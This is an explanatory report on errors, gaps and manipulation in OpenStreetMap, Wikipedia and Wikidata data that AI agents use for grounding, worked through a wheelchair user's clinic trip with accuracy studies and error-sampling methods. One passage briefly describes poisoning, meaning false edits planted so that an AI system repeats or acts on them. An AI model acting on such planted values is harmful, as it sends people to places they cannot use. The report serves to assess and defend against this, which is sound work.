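# Errors and manipulation in crowdsourced reference data used by AI agents

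## What an agent reads when it consults community-edited data

Community-edited data is reference data that members of the public can add to or change. The best-known examples are OpenStreetMap, a map of the world; Wikipedia, the encyclopedia; and Wikidata, a database of facts. Volunteers maintain all three, and anyone may reuse the data. For most of their history their readers were people, but many are now AI agents, programs in which a language model looks things up, chooses a next step and carries it out, such as answering a question or booking a taxi.

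Developers connect agents to these sources because language models remember local detail badly. Basing an answer or action on records the system looks up, rather than on what it learned in training, is called grounding. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 70 questions about the streets of West Lafayette, Indiana. Without tools, the best model scored 12.0%, and GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 3.1%. With tools that query OpenStreetMap, GPT-6 Luna scored 99.3%. But the correct answers came from the same copy of OpenStreetMap that the tools queried, so the score measures how well the agent reads the map. An agent that sends someone to a closed pharmacy would still be marked correct if the map listed it as open.

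Suppose a wheelchair user asks an agent to arrange a trip to a clinic across town. The agent has to find out where the clinic is, when it opens, whether it has a step-free entrance, and whether a wheelchair can get from the drop-off point to that entrance. A mistake about the hours wastes the patient's afternoon, while one about the entrance can leave them on the pavement after the taxi has gone.

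### How OpenStreetMap stores a place

OpenStreetMap has three kinds of object, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Elements*. A node is a point with a latitude and a longitude. A way is an ordered list of up to 2,000 nodes. It forms a line, such as a road, or, if the last node is also the first, it can form an outline, such as a building's. A relation groups nodes, ways and other relations, such as the streets along a bus route. Areas have no type of their own. According to the manual of the Overpass API, a service for querying the map, tags distinguish an area from a road that forms a loop.

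One mapper may enter a clinic as a single node, while another may draw the whole building and mark the entrance as another node on the outline. A query for nodes alone misses every clinic drawn as a building. Both forms are common. Of the 162 places behind the *LimoBench* questions, 63 are points and 99 are polygons.

An object's tags describe what it is and what it is like. A tag is a key and a value, such as wheelchair=yes. Both are free text of up to 255 characters, with no fixed dictionary. By convention, a clinic carries amenity=clinic, an opening_hours tag with a value like "Mo-Fr 08:00-17:00", and a wheelchair tag with the value yes, limited or no, but the database also accepts other spellings and conventions. *Teaching AI to Understand OpenStreetMap Tags* (GanderPL, 2026) presents a tool that lets AI assistants check tags against "the official OpenStreetMap tagging schema". A mapper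 replied that there is no official schema, and that even a "building" might not be a building.

Each object also carries a version number, the time of its last change, the account that made the change and the number of the changeset, which is a group of edits that one user uploads together. A changeset can hold up to 10,000 elements, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Changeset*. Most changesets have a comment and the name of the editing software, and some also name a source. The uploader supplies the comment and the source, and nobody has to confirm either. The time and the account apply to the whole object, not to each tag. If someone corrected the spelling of the clinic's name yesterday, its wheelchair tag also appears to date from yesterday, even if no one has looked at that tag in ten years. The full editing history would reveal this, but many copies of the map leave it out.

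Anyone with a free account can edit OpenStreetMap, and each edit goes straight into the live database. Other volunteers review changesets afterwards, question the mapper in public comments and undo bad work. As of June 2025, OpenStreetMap had about 10.5 million registered contributors and received around four million edits a day, according to *AutoTour* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

### How Wikipedia and Wikidata store a fact

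A Wikipedia article consists of text with footnotes to published sources, often with a summary table (the infobox) at the side. Its page history keeps every earlier version. Anyone can edit most pages, even without an account, but administrators restrict editing on pages with repeated problems. Editors who doubt a sentence can mark it "citation needed" or put a warning banner over the whole article. Under Wikipedia's guidelines, a subject should have received independent published coverage before it gets an article, so a large teaching hospital will have one but a neighbourhood clinic usually will not.

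Wikidata gives every subject a numbered item and stores information about it as statements. Each statement attaches a property and a value to the item, such as the property "coordinate location" and a pair of coordinates for a hospital. Editors can add qualifiers, such as the dates between which the value held. They can also cite sources but don't have to. Each statement is ranked preferred, normal or deprecated. Wikidata attaches rules to properties, for example that a territory normally has one capital, but an edit that breaks a rule triggers a warning and is not blocked. An item can hold conflicting values, so an agent that requests everything Wikidata has on a clinic's address may get two addresses and must use the ranks and dates to choose between them. Anyone can edit most items, and the site keeps every change in the item's history, as Library Carpentry's *What is Wikidata?* teaches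 librarians. A few items, such as the one for the British Library, are closed to the newest users.

For the clinic trip, the supply looks like this:

| What the agent needs | OpenStreetMap | Wikipedia and Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates of the clinic's node or building outline | Coordinates in the Wikidata item, if the clinic has one; an article for a large hospital |
| Opening hours | The opening_hours tag | Seldom the hours themselves; Wikidata may link to the clinic's own website |
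| Step-free entrance | The wheelchair tag on the clinic or on an entrance node | A wheelchair-accessibility property in Wikidata, where an editor has filled it in |
| Passable route | Footpaths, steps, kerbs, surfaces and slopes, which a routing program combines | Nothing that a routing program can use |

The agent relies mostly on OpenStreetMap, the only one of the three sources suitable for planning the route. Even good map data may not help if the agent has the wrong routing tool. The one that Choudhary and colleagues built offers car, bicycle and pedestrian travel, and a pedestrian route may include a flight of stairs.

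### How the data reaches an agent

An agent can get the same wheelchair tag or sentence through several routes, some of which remove more of its context than others.

An agent that searches the web reads the least when it stops at the search results, which may give it only a title and a sentence or two from each page, or a summary written by the search engine's own model. People often stop there too. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports on a University of Washington paper which found that Google's generated answers cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes the metric. That figure concerns human readers, but any person or agent that stops at the summary misses the footnotes, banners and page history, and cannot correct the article.

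An agent can also fetch the page itself. Wikimedia Deutschland, in *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026), counts Wikipedia among the sources that AI systems cite most often and describes a constant mass of requests from bots. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that Wikimedia has found OpenAI's agents visiting millions of pages and making hundreds of thousands of data queries. A fetched page still has its warnings, at least until the software that converts it to plain text for the model removes them.

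For a task like the clinic trip, query tools matter most. Nominatim turns a name or an address into coordinates, Overpass returns every object with given tags inside a given area, and the Wikidata Query Service runs searches written in SPARQL. Agents increasingly reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model discover and call the tools a server offers. Several developers have published MCP servers for OpenStreetMap. Choudhary and colleagues tested one that combines Nominatim, Overpass and a routing program. GPT-6 Luna scored only 50.8% with it, largely because the server had no dedicated tool for some of the tasks. The map data came from the same extract that had supported a score of 99.3%. Some failures of grounded agents therefore have nothing to do with the data, and anyone who investigates a bad answer has to rule these out first.

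Wikidata has a server of this kind too. Saadé (2025), who manages AI work at Wikimedia Deutschland, presented one that lets a model search for items, explore properties and run SPARQL queries. The approach reduces "hallucinations and misinformation", according to the programme note for Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP*, a later conference session. The claim about hallucinations is plausible, because a model that can look up an identifier is less likely to invent one. But the approach reduces misinformation only to the extent that Wikidata's statements are true, since a well-formed query returns false statements as readily as true ones.

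Researchers have built applications on these services. Xu and colleagues' phone app names the buildings in a tourist's photograph by matching them with objects from Overpass, and *SPOT* (2025) describes a tool that lets investigative journalists search OpenStreetMap in plain language.

Companies often work from a copy of community-edited data. *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (Wikimedia Enterprise, 2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as users of data feeds from the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm. Customers can request the latest version of a single article, download an hourly snapshot, or stream changes as they happen. Wikimedia Enterprise also offers Wikidata through the single-request and streaming feeds. The Overture Maps Foundation (2026), a consortium of technology companies, promotes map layers built partly on OpenStreetMap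 as "ground truth" for AI. An agent that uses such a product sees the company's copy, whose age depends on how often the company refreshes it.

The last way community-edited data reaches an agent is through the training data of its language model. Wikimedia Enterprise describes Wikipedia as one of the highest-quality datasets for training these models, and a trained model can repeat that content without looking anything up. The scores without tools in *LimoBench* suggest that this memory is close to useless for finding a particular door on a street. It could still do harm on the clinic trip if a query returns nothing and the agent makes a plausible guess from memory.

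### Four faults in a record

If the clinic has two steps at its door but the map has wheelchair=yes, the tag could be wrong for several reasons. A mapper may have mistaken the ramp of the pharmacy next door for the clinic's, which is an honest error. The tag may be outdated, correct until builders moved the entrance last spring. Or perhaps someone who knew about the steps entered "yes" anyway. That is a deliberate falsehood, and an edit that the editor knows is false or damaging counts as vandalism. If the purpose is to make an AI system repeat the falsehood or act on it, the edit is called poisoning, which researchers have also tried in experiments.

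An agent receives the same value whether a record is outdated, mistaken or vandalized, but the three kinds of error turn up in different places and might be found in different ways. Outdated records are more common where places change fast and few mappers live. Honest errors are more scattered, though a common misunderstanding can repeat them across a whole town. Vandals choose their targets, so the rate of accidental errors is no guide to where vandalism will occur. If 2% of wheelchair tags are wrong by accident, a patient can use that rate to estimate the risk of a wrong tag at a randomly chosen clinic, but not at one that someone has singled out.

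The fourth fault is a gap, where the data lacks something that exists in the world. Completeness is the share of real things of a given kind that the data records. A missing wheelchair tag on a mapped clinic is easy to handle, because the agent can notice the empty field and ask. A missing staircase is much worse, because if nobody has mapped the steps halfway along a footpath, the data gives a routing program no basis for avoiding the path, and the program's output doesn't show that anything is missing.

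Wikidata lets editors distinguish wrong values from outdated ones. Its help pages ask editors to keep a wrong value but rank it as deprecated, and to add start and end dates to a value that was once correct. An agent that reads ranks and dates can then avoid both kinds of error, if an editor has noticed the problem. In OpenStreetMap, a new value replaces the old one, which remains only in the object's history.

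### Where the reader's doubt goes

People who use Wikipedia or a volunteer map have learned some caution. They notice a banner, an odd sentence, or a photograph that does not match the description, and if the matter is important they phone the clinic. An agent may do none of this, partly because its designers pass on only some of the data. In the tourist app, the software of Xu and colleagues reduces each map object to its coordinates, name, category, contents and surroundings before the language model sees it, leaving out the editor and the date of the last edit. That is sensible for naming buildings in a photograph, but a designer who did the same for the clinic trip would remove most of the information that could lead a model to suspect a record.

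Confidence in the source can also rest on evidence that doesn't measure accuracy. Xu and colleagues call OpenStreetMap a "reliable" knowledge base after comparing it with a Google service that typically returns about six places near a point. For the same area, OpenStreetMap returned 451 nodes, 59 ways and a relation. The comparison shows that OpenStreetMap is richer but does not test whether its data is correct. The safeguards in Choudhary and colleagues' tools have a similar limit. They reject impossible coordinates and unknown identifiers, so they catch badly formed requests but not false values.

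An agent can quickly check this data by fetching the clinic's own website, comparing the hours, and reading the history of the wheelchair tag. But someone has to build those steps in, or the model has to take them unprompted, and a tool's reply of `wheelchair=yes` gives little indication that the value needs checking.

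## Measuring the accuracy of community-edited data

Whether it is worth making an agent check the clinic's record depends on how often such records are wrong. Mapping agencies describe the quality of their data with an international standard, ISO's *Geographic information* (2023), better known by its number, ISO 19157-1. Fonte, Antoniou and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing VGI Data Quality*, apply the 2013 edition to volunteered geographic information, meaning map data that the public contributes. That edition has six elements:

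| Element | What it covers | A failure on the clinic trip |
|---|---|---|
| Positional accuracy | How close the recorded position is to the true one | The taxi stops at the building next door |
| Thematic accuracy | Whether the category and the tags are right | The map has wheelchair=yes, but the door has two steps |
| Temporal quality | Whether the dates are right and the record is still current | The patient arrives on a Wednesday afternoon, when the clinic no longer opens |
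| Logical consistency | Whether the data obeys its own structural rules | A footpath stops a metre short of the street it joins, so the routing program sends the patient the long way round |
| Completeness | Whether real things are missing, or the data includes things that do not exist | An unmapped staircase blocks the route, or the clinic closed and is still on the map |
| Usability | Whether the data is good enough for a given purpose | The tag is right for the building but does not say which of its three doors has the ramp |

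The first five elements measure a dataset against its own specification. Usability depends on the user, so a map can pass on the first five and still fail on the sixth. ISO removed usability from its model in the 2023 edition. That edition sets no minimum level of quality, but it lets users write down their own requirements and test the data against them. OpenStreetMap has no binding specification, so its users have little alternative to doing this. For the clinic trip, an operator might require the entrance to be within three metres of its true position and the wheelchair tag to have been checked on site in the past year.

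The second requirement is hard to test. Fonte and colleagues point out that the date that matters is often the date of the observation, but a record may carry only the upload date. If a mapper traces a building today from a five-year-old aerial photograph, the record carries today's date.

### Comparing the map with a reference

The most direct way to measure accuracy, called extrinsic measurement, is to compare the data with a source that the researcher has reason to trust more, such as an official map. In the classic example, *How Good is Volunteered Geographical Information?* (Haklay, 2010) compared OpenStreetMap's early coverage of England with maps from the Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency.

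Two maps never draw a road along exactly the same line, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Haklay used a method that Goodchild and Hunter had published in 1997, and Heidelberg University's *Exercise 03* takes students through it on current data. For motorways, it works like this:

1. Draw a strip around each motorway on the official map, reaching 20 metres to either side of the line.
2. Draw a much thinner strip around the same motorway in OpenStreetMap, reaching one metre to either side.
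3. Calculate how much of the thin strip's area falls inside the wide one.

The thin strip along a 10-kilometre stretch of motorway covers about 20,000 square metres. If 16,000 of those fall inside the wide strip, the overlap is 80%.

Haklay compared OpenStreetMap data from March 2008 with Ordnance Survey data and found an overlap of about 80% for motorways. On average, OpenStreetMap's positions were within about six metres of the Ordnance Survey's. The average difference in five areas of London ranged from 3.17 to 8.33 metres.

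That was a good result for a map that amateurs had begun less than four years earlier. *Towards Quality Metrics for OpenStreetMap* (Mooney, Corcoran and Winstanley, 2010) quotes Haklay's verdict that the map's positions were "as good if not better" than those in the official dataset he used. A driver on a motorway would not notice a six-metre error, but at the clinic six metres can be the distance between the ramp and the pharmacy's front door.

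The overlap score also doesn't account for roads that nobody has drawn, because it measures only how much of the OpenStreetMap road lies near the official one. Haklay assessed coverage separately, and the result was much weaker. OpenStreetMap had captured about 29% of England's area, and about 24% of that consisted of lines without a complete set of attributes. According to Mooney and colleagues, coverage then grew to 51.2% by March 2009 and 69.8% a year later, so the 29% figure was well out of date by 2010.

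Many of the best-known accuracy figures are about as old as Haklay's. Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into OpenStreetMap Research Since its Inception (2008–2024)*, analysed 1,926 publications and found that researchers' interest had moved from the data's quality towards its uses. Old figures may understate how good the map is now, especially for roads, but they can't show by how much.

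Results for one kind of object are also weak evidence about another. Mooney and colleagues compared the shapes of Irish lakes in OpenStreetMap with those in official data. They used a function that records how the direction of a lake's outline changes along its length, then converted the distance *d* between two such functions into a similarity score, 1/(1 + *d*), which is 1 for identical shapes. The official data had 12,080 lakes and OpenStreetMap had 1,722, of which only 900 were directly comparable. Just over 30% of these scored 0.8 or more, which three people had judged by eye to mean "very similar". More than 52% counted as completely dissimilar. The likely reason is that volunteers had drawn the shores with too few points, on average one every 86 metres.

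### When the volunteers are right and the reference is wrong

An extrinsic study treats every disagreement as the volunteers' error, which is unfair where the official map is worse. Fonte and colleagues cite work showing that volunteered data is more complete and more accurate than official data in some parts of the world. It can also be more current, since residents tend to notice a change on their street before a survey team returns. Mooney and colleagues report that changes to city roads appeared in OpenStreetMap long before other providers had them.

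Researchers can avoid assuming that either map is correct by comparing both with a third source. Fonte and colleagues describe a 2013 study that measured OpenStreetMap and official American road data against independent stereo aerial images. This method treats the two datasets more or less equally, but suitable images existed only for a very small area.

Volunteers can also do well at classification, which is closer to what an agent needs from a tag. People with local knowledge have classified roads with an average accuracy of over 92%. In another test that Fonte and colleagues review, untrained volunteers were as good as experts at judging human impact on a landscape from images. The experts did better on some types of land cover, though the volunteers improved over time, especially when they got feedback. OpenStreetMap allows similar feedback through changeset comments, but a mapper who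 enters a wrong wheelchair value will only hear about it if another mapper checks the entrance in person.

### Inferring quality from the editing history

Good reference datasets are often expensive, restrictively licensed or nonexistent. For example, no national agency offers a downloadable register of step-free clinic doors that covers cities worldwide. Intrinsic measurement needs no reference dataset because it uses signs of quality in the data itself: how many versions an object has had, how stable it has been, how often others have undone changes to it, and who made the changes. iOSMAnalyzer, a tool from 2014, calculates more than 25 such indicators from OpenStreetMap's history alone.

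*Exploring the Potential of Machine and Deep Learning Models for OpenStreetMap* (Miloudi and Meguenni, 2023) describes an intrinsic study of Mozambique that used a clustering algorithm to group contributors by their behaviour. The study found that 25% of contributors had supplied 93% of the data, so the map's quality there depends heavily on a small group. These figures are not an error rate, because they don't show whether those contributors are excellent mappers or careless ones. Miloudi and Meguenni accept that intrinsic methods cannot replace a check on the ground or a comparison with a reference.

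Much intrinsic work assumes that more editors mean better data. Programmers know this as Linus's law, which says that with enough people looking at the code, someone will find each bug. The mapped positions of English roads become more accurate as the number of contributors rises, but improve little beyond about 15 contributors. Fonte and colleagues add that frequent changes to the same object can make its data worse.

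One plausible reason for the levelling off is that people correct the errors they notice, and a road 40 metres out of place is easier to notice than one four metres out. The assumption looks even weaker for the clinic's entrance. Anyone with an aerial photograph can see that a building is in the wrong place, but the two steps at its door are visible only to someone who goes there, or perhaps in a street-level photo. Twenty people may have edited the clinic's outline, name and phone number without any of them having looked at the door.

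A long period without edits is just as ambiguous. It might mean that many people have looked at the record and found nothing to fix, or that no one has looked.

### Attributes are weaker than positions

Most of the studies above measure the accuracy of geometry, because official maps provide good geometry for comparison. An agent planning a visit depends at least as much on attributes, but there is less evidence about their accuracy, and it is less encouraging.

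The first problem with building types is vagueness. A mapper can tag a house as building=house or just as building=yes, and both are valid. *Urban context and delivery performance* (2024), which models courier delivery times, found that the balance between the two tags differed across its six cities. An agent's counts of houses by tag would therefore partly reflect local mapping habits. *National-Scale Multimodal Accessibility Fields from Open Geospatial Data* (2026) likewise describes OpenStreetMap's raw categories as noisy and unsuited to analysis until cleaned.

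Researchers can often check only whether a tag is present, not whether it is correct. *How Good Is Open Bicycle Infrastructure Data?* (2023) had no ground truth for the four attributes of Denmark's cycling infrastructure it examined, including surface, so it measured how many objects had the tags. By that measure, a city where every path is tagged surface=asphalt would get a perfect score even if half the paths were gravel. Whether that tag is correct matters much more to a wheelchair user than whether it is present.

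Commercial data can have similar gaps, so switching from volunteers' data to a company's would not necessarily solve the problem. *Overture POI data for the United Kingdom* (2023) compared places from Overture, a consortium of technology companies, with a trusted list of British supermarkets. The positions were fairly accurate, but how complete the attributes were depended on whether a record came from Meta or Microsoft.

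A benchmark from Zurich comes closest to testing the clinic trip. Armitage, Tsochantaridis and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, collected accessibility information on 4,514 places from Google Places, the Swiss accessibility guide Ginto, official websites, reviews and photographs. An AI agent reconciled the sources, and people reviewed samples and filled in missing values. The data contained evidence of at least one feature relevant to people with mobility disabilities for 82.7% of the places, but for hearing disabilities the figure was 4.4%. Even the higher figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a place with an accessible parking space and no information about its entrance would count.

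The researchers then asked ten AI models 900 questions each, such as whether a named building had wheelchair-accessible parking. An answer counted as safe if it settled every feature in the question and all its claims matched the reference data. It counted as contradictory if at least one claim conflicted with that data. When GPT-5.2 could search the web, it gave 167 safe answers and 88 contradictory ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 69 safe answers and 85 contradictory ones. For the eight closed models, contradictory answers made up 35% to 55% of the safe and contradictory answers combined. Most of the remaining answers were unverified, often because the model did not give a definite answer.

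The 35% figure combines errors in the data with the models' misreadings of it, so it is not the error rate of accessibility data on the web. The reference data also comes from digital sources, which may not reflect the buildings' current state. The automatic scoring was too lenient with some models. In a sample of 30 answers from Grok 4.3, it rated 14 as safe, while human raters accepted only six. The benchmark does show that when a model gives a definite answer about access, even just after searching for it, the answer is often wrong.

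Some model answers were too general to judge easily. For example, the answer would be that a place was wheelchair-accessible when the question was about its main entrance. OpenStreetMap's wheelchair=yes tag can cause the same confusion if it is on the building and the agent needs to know about a particular door.

None of these studies checked opening hours. An operator who needs an error rate for them will probably have to measure it, which is manageable for one city.

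### Whether a reference supports the claim

There is seldom a master copy of the facts to check Wikipedia and Wikidata against, but both cite references. Wikidata's guidelines, quoted in *WDV* (2022), describe it as "a secondary knowledge base" that collects knowledge and links to its sources, not as a database of facts about the world. On that view, a statement is acceptable if a good source supports it. Checking a statement means finding out whether the source supports it, and then whether the source is right.

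Suppose a Wikidata item says that a hospital is wheelchair-accessible and cites the hospital's website. The link may be dead, or it may lead to a home page that doesn't mention access. Even if the page confirms the claim, it may have been written before the hospital moved its entrance, in which case the reference supports a false statement.

Researchers have made more progress on the first step than on the second. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) judges references by how relevant they are to the claim, how authoritative the source is and how easily a reader can get to it. It fully automates the relevance check only for the easy cases, where the link leads to another database that returns structured data. The program searches that data for the three parts of the statement: the subject, the property and the value. For the hospital, these would be its name,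 its accessibility and "accessible".

An ordinary web page is harder to check, because it expresses the same fact in free text and in any of hundreds of languages. *WDV* addresses part of this problem with a collection of Wikidata statements turned into sentences, which a language model can then compare with the text of the source. An agent could run the same comparison on a Wikipedia sentence and the source cited in its footnote. This would catch a citation unrelated to the claim, and it might catch a value that someone changed while leaving the old footnote in place. It would not catch an error in the source itself.

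An agent can also overrate a reference from another database. If that database copied its value from Wikidata, the two values will match perfectly, but the match is no evidence that the value is correct.

### Measuring the error rate for one task

The single accuracy figure that developers sometimes want for OpenStreetMap would be an average over billions of objects, most of which are irrelevant to their task. Weigell (2023), in *Data coverage, richness, and quality of OpenStreetMap for special interest tags*, studied wayside crosses in Bavaria and estimated that the map had only a sixth to a third of them. Earlier research had found very high completeness for roads and museums, especially in the western world. A joint average would mislead both a traveller looking for a museum and one looking for a wayside cross. Completeness also differs greatly between regions.

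A map's average accuracy can hide errors in a rare type of tag. Suppose 98% of the records are roads and buildings, and 98% of those are correct. The other 2% are wheelchair tags, of which only 60% are correct. The accuracy of the whole map is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.60, or about 97%. An agent that relied on that figure would expect about 3% of the wheelchair tags to be wrong, when the actual error rate is 40%.

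A better approach is to sample the records that the agent will act on. ISO 19157-1 has an annex on sampling methods, but in the basic version, the operator lists every clinic in the city with wheelchair=yes, picks 100 at random and sends someone to check each entrance. The sample leaves out clinics tagged "no" because a wrong "no" takes away one of the patient's options, while a wrong "yes" sends them to a clinic they can't enter. Phoning is cheaper than visiting, but a receptionist may overlook a small step that they cross every day.

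Say that eight of the 100 doors turn out to have steps. The best estimate of the error rate is 8%, but another random hundred would probably have given a slightly different number. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For small counts, a good choice is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the share of errors in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

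With *p* = 0.08 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from 4.1% to 15.0%, so the operator can't rule out that one "yes" in seven is wrong. Visiting 400 clinics and finding 32 errors would give an interval of 5.7% to 11.1%, which is about half as wide but takes four times as many visits.

A sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. If the first 30 doors checked are all step-free, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of checks, so an operator who wants to be confident that the error rate is below 1% needs about 300 visits without finding an error.

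The result applies only to that tag in that city at that time. A trip also depends on other data being correct. If the location, hours, entrance and route were each correct 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would be correct on about 81% of trips.

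## Checking coverage where the agent will act

A sample of clinics tagged wheelchair=yes can't include a clinic that nobody has mapped. If the map lacks the clinic nearest to the patient, the agent may send them across town unnecessarily, and the sample's error rate won't reveal the problem. The operator must check completeness separately, in the area where the agent will work, because coverage in one city is a poor guide to coverage in another.

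### Buildings

The broadest evidence concerns buildings. Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data*, estimated how much of the building stock OpenStreetMap had in 13,189 urban centres. These are dense areas of at least 50,000 people, and about half of the world's population lives in them. No worldwide register of buildings exists, so the researchers used a model to predict what a complete map would contain:

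1. Divide the urban centres into squares of one square kilometre, about 666,000 in all.
2. Add up the building area in each square that has reference data. The reference was official data where possible, and otherwise outlines that Microsoft's software had detected in aerial images. Together they covered 6,633 of the centres.
3. Train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict that area from population, land cover, night-time light, the region's level of development and the length of its main roads.
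4. Predict the building area of every urban centre, and divide the area that OpenStreetMap shows by the prediction.

The researchers compared building areas rather than building counts because one map may show a terrace as a single building and another as twenty houses. For places left out of the training, the model's completeness estimates were off by an average of 6.7 percentage points.

In January 2023, OpenStreetMap had more than 80% of the building area in 1,848 urban centres, where 16% of the urban population lived. It had less than 20% in 9,163 centres, home to 48% of that population. The average centre was 24% complete, with large differences between regions:

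| Region | Average building completeness | Share of building data from organised humanitarian mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 71% | 1.1% |
| North America | 64% | 0.2% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 30% | 51.1% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 20% | 15.2% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 20% | 13.4% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 12% | 16.9% |
| South Asia | 9% | 17.8% |

A country's wealth is an unreliable guide to its coverage, for the reason shown in the last column. Groups such as the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team recruit volunteers online to map buildings and roads after disasters, and organised efforts of this kind supplied about half of the building data in Sub-Saharan Africa's urban centres. Coverage averaged 28% in cities in the least developed regions, compared with 15% in regions of medium development, 17% in regions of high development and 59% in the most developed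 regions.

A volunteer on another continent can trace a building from an aerial image but can't see that it is a clinic. Herfort and colleagues point out that public health programmes also need to know what buildings are used for, and that this information often exists for only a small subset. As a rough indication of how small, *Building Bigraphs of the real world* (2025) reports that only 13% of about 643 million buildings in OpenStreetMap had either a name or a full street address. Even in the English county of Cambridgeshire, the share was 30.6%. These figures don't measure the share of clinics that are missing, because a clinic may be mapped as a separate node inside an unnamed outline. But an agent can't infer that clinics are mapped just because buildings are.

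A city's average coverage can also be misleading. In Las Vegas, mappers had covered a few neighbourhoods very well and left large parts of the city blank. Abidjan, in Ivory Coast, had large areas that were fully mapped, while whole neighbourhoods were missing. Paris was close to complete almost everywhere. Herfort and colleagues published their estimates for each square kilometre, so an operator can check coverage in the districts where patients live and where the clinics are.

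These estimates are more likely to be too high than too low where Microsoft's data served as the reference. If Microsoft's software missed buildings, the model would have predicted too few, making OpenStreetMap look more complete than it was. The model also had no training data for China, where the law prevents mapping for OpenStreetMap, and the study didn't cover rural areas.

The same team repeated the analysis with data up to May 2024 in GIScience Heidelberg's *Analysis of OSM building data completeness using new data*, and found that average completeness had risen by 2.8% since January 2023. That is slow progress, whether it means percentage points or a relative increase. Some cities changed much faster. Montreal gained 37.9%, and Lagos gained more than any other urban centre of over 150 square kilometres. A completeness figure from 2023 may therefore be accurate for some cities but badly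 out of date for others.

*GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025) provides a rough check on the worldwide picture. It combined several sources, including OpenStreetMap, into a dataset of 2.75 billion buildings. The 643 million buildings in OpenStreetMap would be 23% of that total, but *GlobalBuildingAtlas* lists only 450 million for OpenStreetMap, which would be 16%. Both shares include rural areas and are based on the number of buildings rather than their area, so they support the order of magnitude but not the exact figure.

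### Roads

Roads are much more complete. In *The world's user-generated road map is more than 80% complete*, Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball (2017) estimated each country's coverage in two independent ways, from visual checks and from the map's history, since additions tend to level off once few roads remain to be drawn. They concluded that OpenStreetMap had about 83% of the world's roads in January 2016, and that more than 40% of countries, including some developing ones, had a fully mapped network. Coverage was best in dense cities and in sparsely populated areas. An update in their *Supporting information* (2017) raised the worldwide figure to 89%.

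Companies account for part of the difference between road and building coverage. According to Herfort and colleagues, corporate mappers have edited nearly 20% of the world's road network but contributed only about 0.1% of the building data in urban centres. *Street Network Models and Indicators for Every Urban Area in the World* (2020) describes road coverage as generally good, and coverage of other objects as better in developed countries than elsewhere and in cities than in small towns.

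A wheelchair user needs more than the main roads, and a map can cover those well while missing many quieter ones. *Investigating the completeness and omission roads of OpenStreetMap data in Hubei, China* (Zhou and Lin, 2019) compares OpenStreetMap with Baidu Maps, a commercial service. Zhou and Lin divided the province's urban areas into street blocks enclosed by roads, and counted a block as complete if Baidu showed no road inside it that OpenStreetMap lacked. In 13 of the 16 administrative divisions, fewer than 40% of the blocks were complete. When they counted only roads busy enough for Baidu to show live traffic, completeness exceeded 80% in 14 of the 16.

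Zhou and Lin found that more than 90% of the missing public roads had a single lane, and many were unnamed links from a main road to a housing estate or a commercial building. They reasonably call such roads unimportant to the network as a whole, but one of them may be the only way from the main road to the clinic.

Routes for pedestrians and cyclists made up no more than about 10% of the missing length in most divisions, probably because Baidu's map was made mainly for drivers and lacked many of those routes too. Comparing the maps can't reveal routes missing from both, so the low share is weak evidence of good coverage.

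### Using detected buildings as a check

Google and Microsoft publish building outlines that their software detected in aerial and satellite images. These outlines can show where OpenStreetMap's coverage is thin, but they can't replace it for the clinic trip because they don't include names, opening hours or doors.

Okyere, Lu and Brunn (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality*, compared the companies' outlines with OpenStreetMap in five cities. Their main measure was intersection over union: the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't touch. The results for Microsoft's data were:

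| City | Buildings in OpenStreetMap | Buildings in Microsoft's data | Average intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 791,895 | 1,363,472 | 0.84 |
| Berlin | 499,530 | 362,174 | 0.68 |
| Accra | 292,038 | 1,316,415 | 0.56 |
| Nairobi | 500,238 | 325,532 | 0.52 |
| Caracas | 12,395 | 179,303 | 0.46 |

For Berlin, the researchers used a product that merges Microsoft's and Google's outlines.

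The last column gives the main result, but it is a poor measure of completeness because the average includes only buildings that appear in both datasets. If OpenStreetMap had only a hundred perfectly drawn houses in a city of a million people, the score could still be 1. The building counts are more useful for judging completeness. In Caracas, Microsoft's software found more than 14 times as many buildings as the volunteers had drawn, so an agent that finds no clinic in OpenStreetMap there has little evidence that none exists.

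Building outlines detected by software also have gaps. About 59% of the OpenStreetMap buildings in Caracas had no match in Microsoft's data, and in Nairobi volunteers had drawn more buildings than Microsoft's software had found. Counts can also differ because one source splits a building that the other draws as a whole. *A comparative assessment of global building and settlement datasets* (2026) cites a comparison of four datasets across Africa, including OpenStreetMap, in which agreement between any two was generally 0.40 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

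Merging the sources helps, and the Overture Maps Foundation does this for its building layer. But *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (2026) explains that the layer's coverage still depends on the datasets that go into it. A merged layer may also make a neighbourhood look well mapped when it has only software-generated building outlines and no tagged clinics.

### Countries and languages in Wikipedia and Wikidata

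Wikipedia requires independent published sources about a subject, so a hospital in a country with few newspapers online is less likely to have an article than an equally large one in Germany. In Wikidata, by contrast, a single import of a health ministry's list of hospitals may make one country's coverage almost complete, while a neighbouring country has only the few items that individual editors have created. An operator can check a country's coverage by counting its hospitals with the Wikidata Query Service and comparing the result with the health ministry's total.

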